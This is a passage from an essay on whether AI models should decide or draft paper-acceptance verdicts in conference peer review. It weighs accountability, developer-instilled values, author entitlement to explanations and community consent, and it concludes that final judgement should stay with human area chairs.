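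A model might judge more reliably than a person whether a paper's proof is complete. But decisions also depend on standards that reflect what researchers in the field want, such as whether doubling a network's speed is worth a small loss of accuracy. A model can predict what those researchers would have said, but it has no stake in the answer, and if it learned from past decisions, it would tend to apply past tastes. Area chairs are also authors and reviewers, so they are subject to the standards they set, and colleagues can argue with them. Turner thinks AI can take over much of the work of improving papers but would still have an accountable person decide what a field should read.

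Letting a model decide would also bring its developer's choices into the standard for accepting papers. Verma found that the OpenAI models in his study emphasised benevolence, tolerance of other views and self-directed thinking. He attributes such preferences to the companies that train the models and the people they hire to rate answers. These are good qualities in an assistant, but a research community didn't choose them as its criteria.

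A rejected author, who may have lost a year's work or a chance at a job, also has a claim to an explanation from someone who believes the reasons given and could change their mind if the author showed those reasons were wrong. A model can write a fuller explanation than many area chairs do, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict, and it can be sent without anyone in the field believing it.

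The reply is that many human decisions don't meet this standard either. A different committee would have rejected about half the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2021. Some area chairs spend only ten minutes on a paper. Turner's paper on using AI in peer review has spent more than six months under review because at least one reviewer was unavailable or unresponsive after a revision. An author who waits that long for two careless lines has been reviewed by a peer only nominally, and it isn't obvious that this shows the author more respect than a prompt, accurate and detailed explanation from a machine would.

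A research community could also choose to delegate decisions to a model, as it already does to area chairs whom most authors never meet. If its members openly agreed to use a particular model and could revoke that choice, the model's verdicts would have a better claim to legitimacy than if organisers had introduced it without asking. Members haven't agreed to this so far. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers didn't support official AI-generated reviews, and letting a model decide would give it more power than letting it write reviews.

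The reply therefore shows that conferences need to improve human decisions, not that a model has the right to replace them. A careless area chair breaks a duty she has accepted, and the program chairs can hold her to it, whereas a model has no such duty. *Fighting Fire with Fire* bases legitimacy on procedure instead, recommending that journals use AI openly, restrict it to tasks they can validate, give authors a right to respond, and leave responsibility for final judgements with human reviewers.

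Under those conditions, the objection hardly applies to a summary, which informs an area chair's judgement without replacing it. Nor does it rule out a draft if she decides on the verdict and its reasons before the model writes them up. But if she submits a draft without reading the reviews, she has signed a verdict without judging the paper, and the objection applies to her meta-review as fully as to a machine decision.
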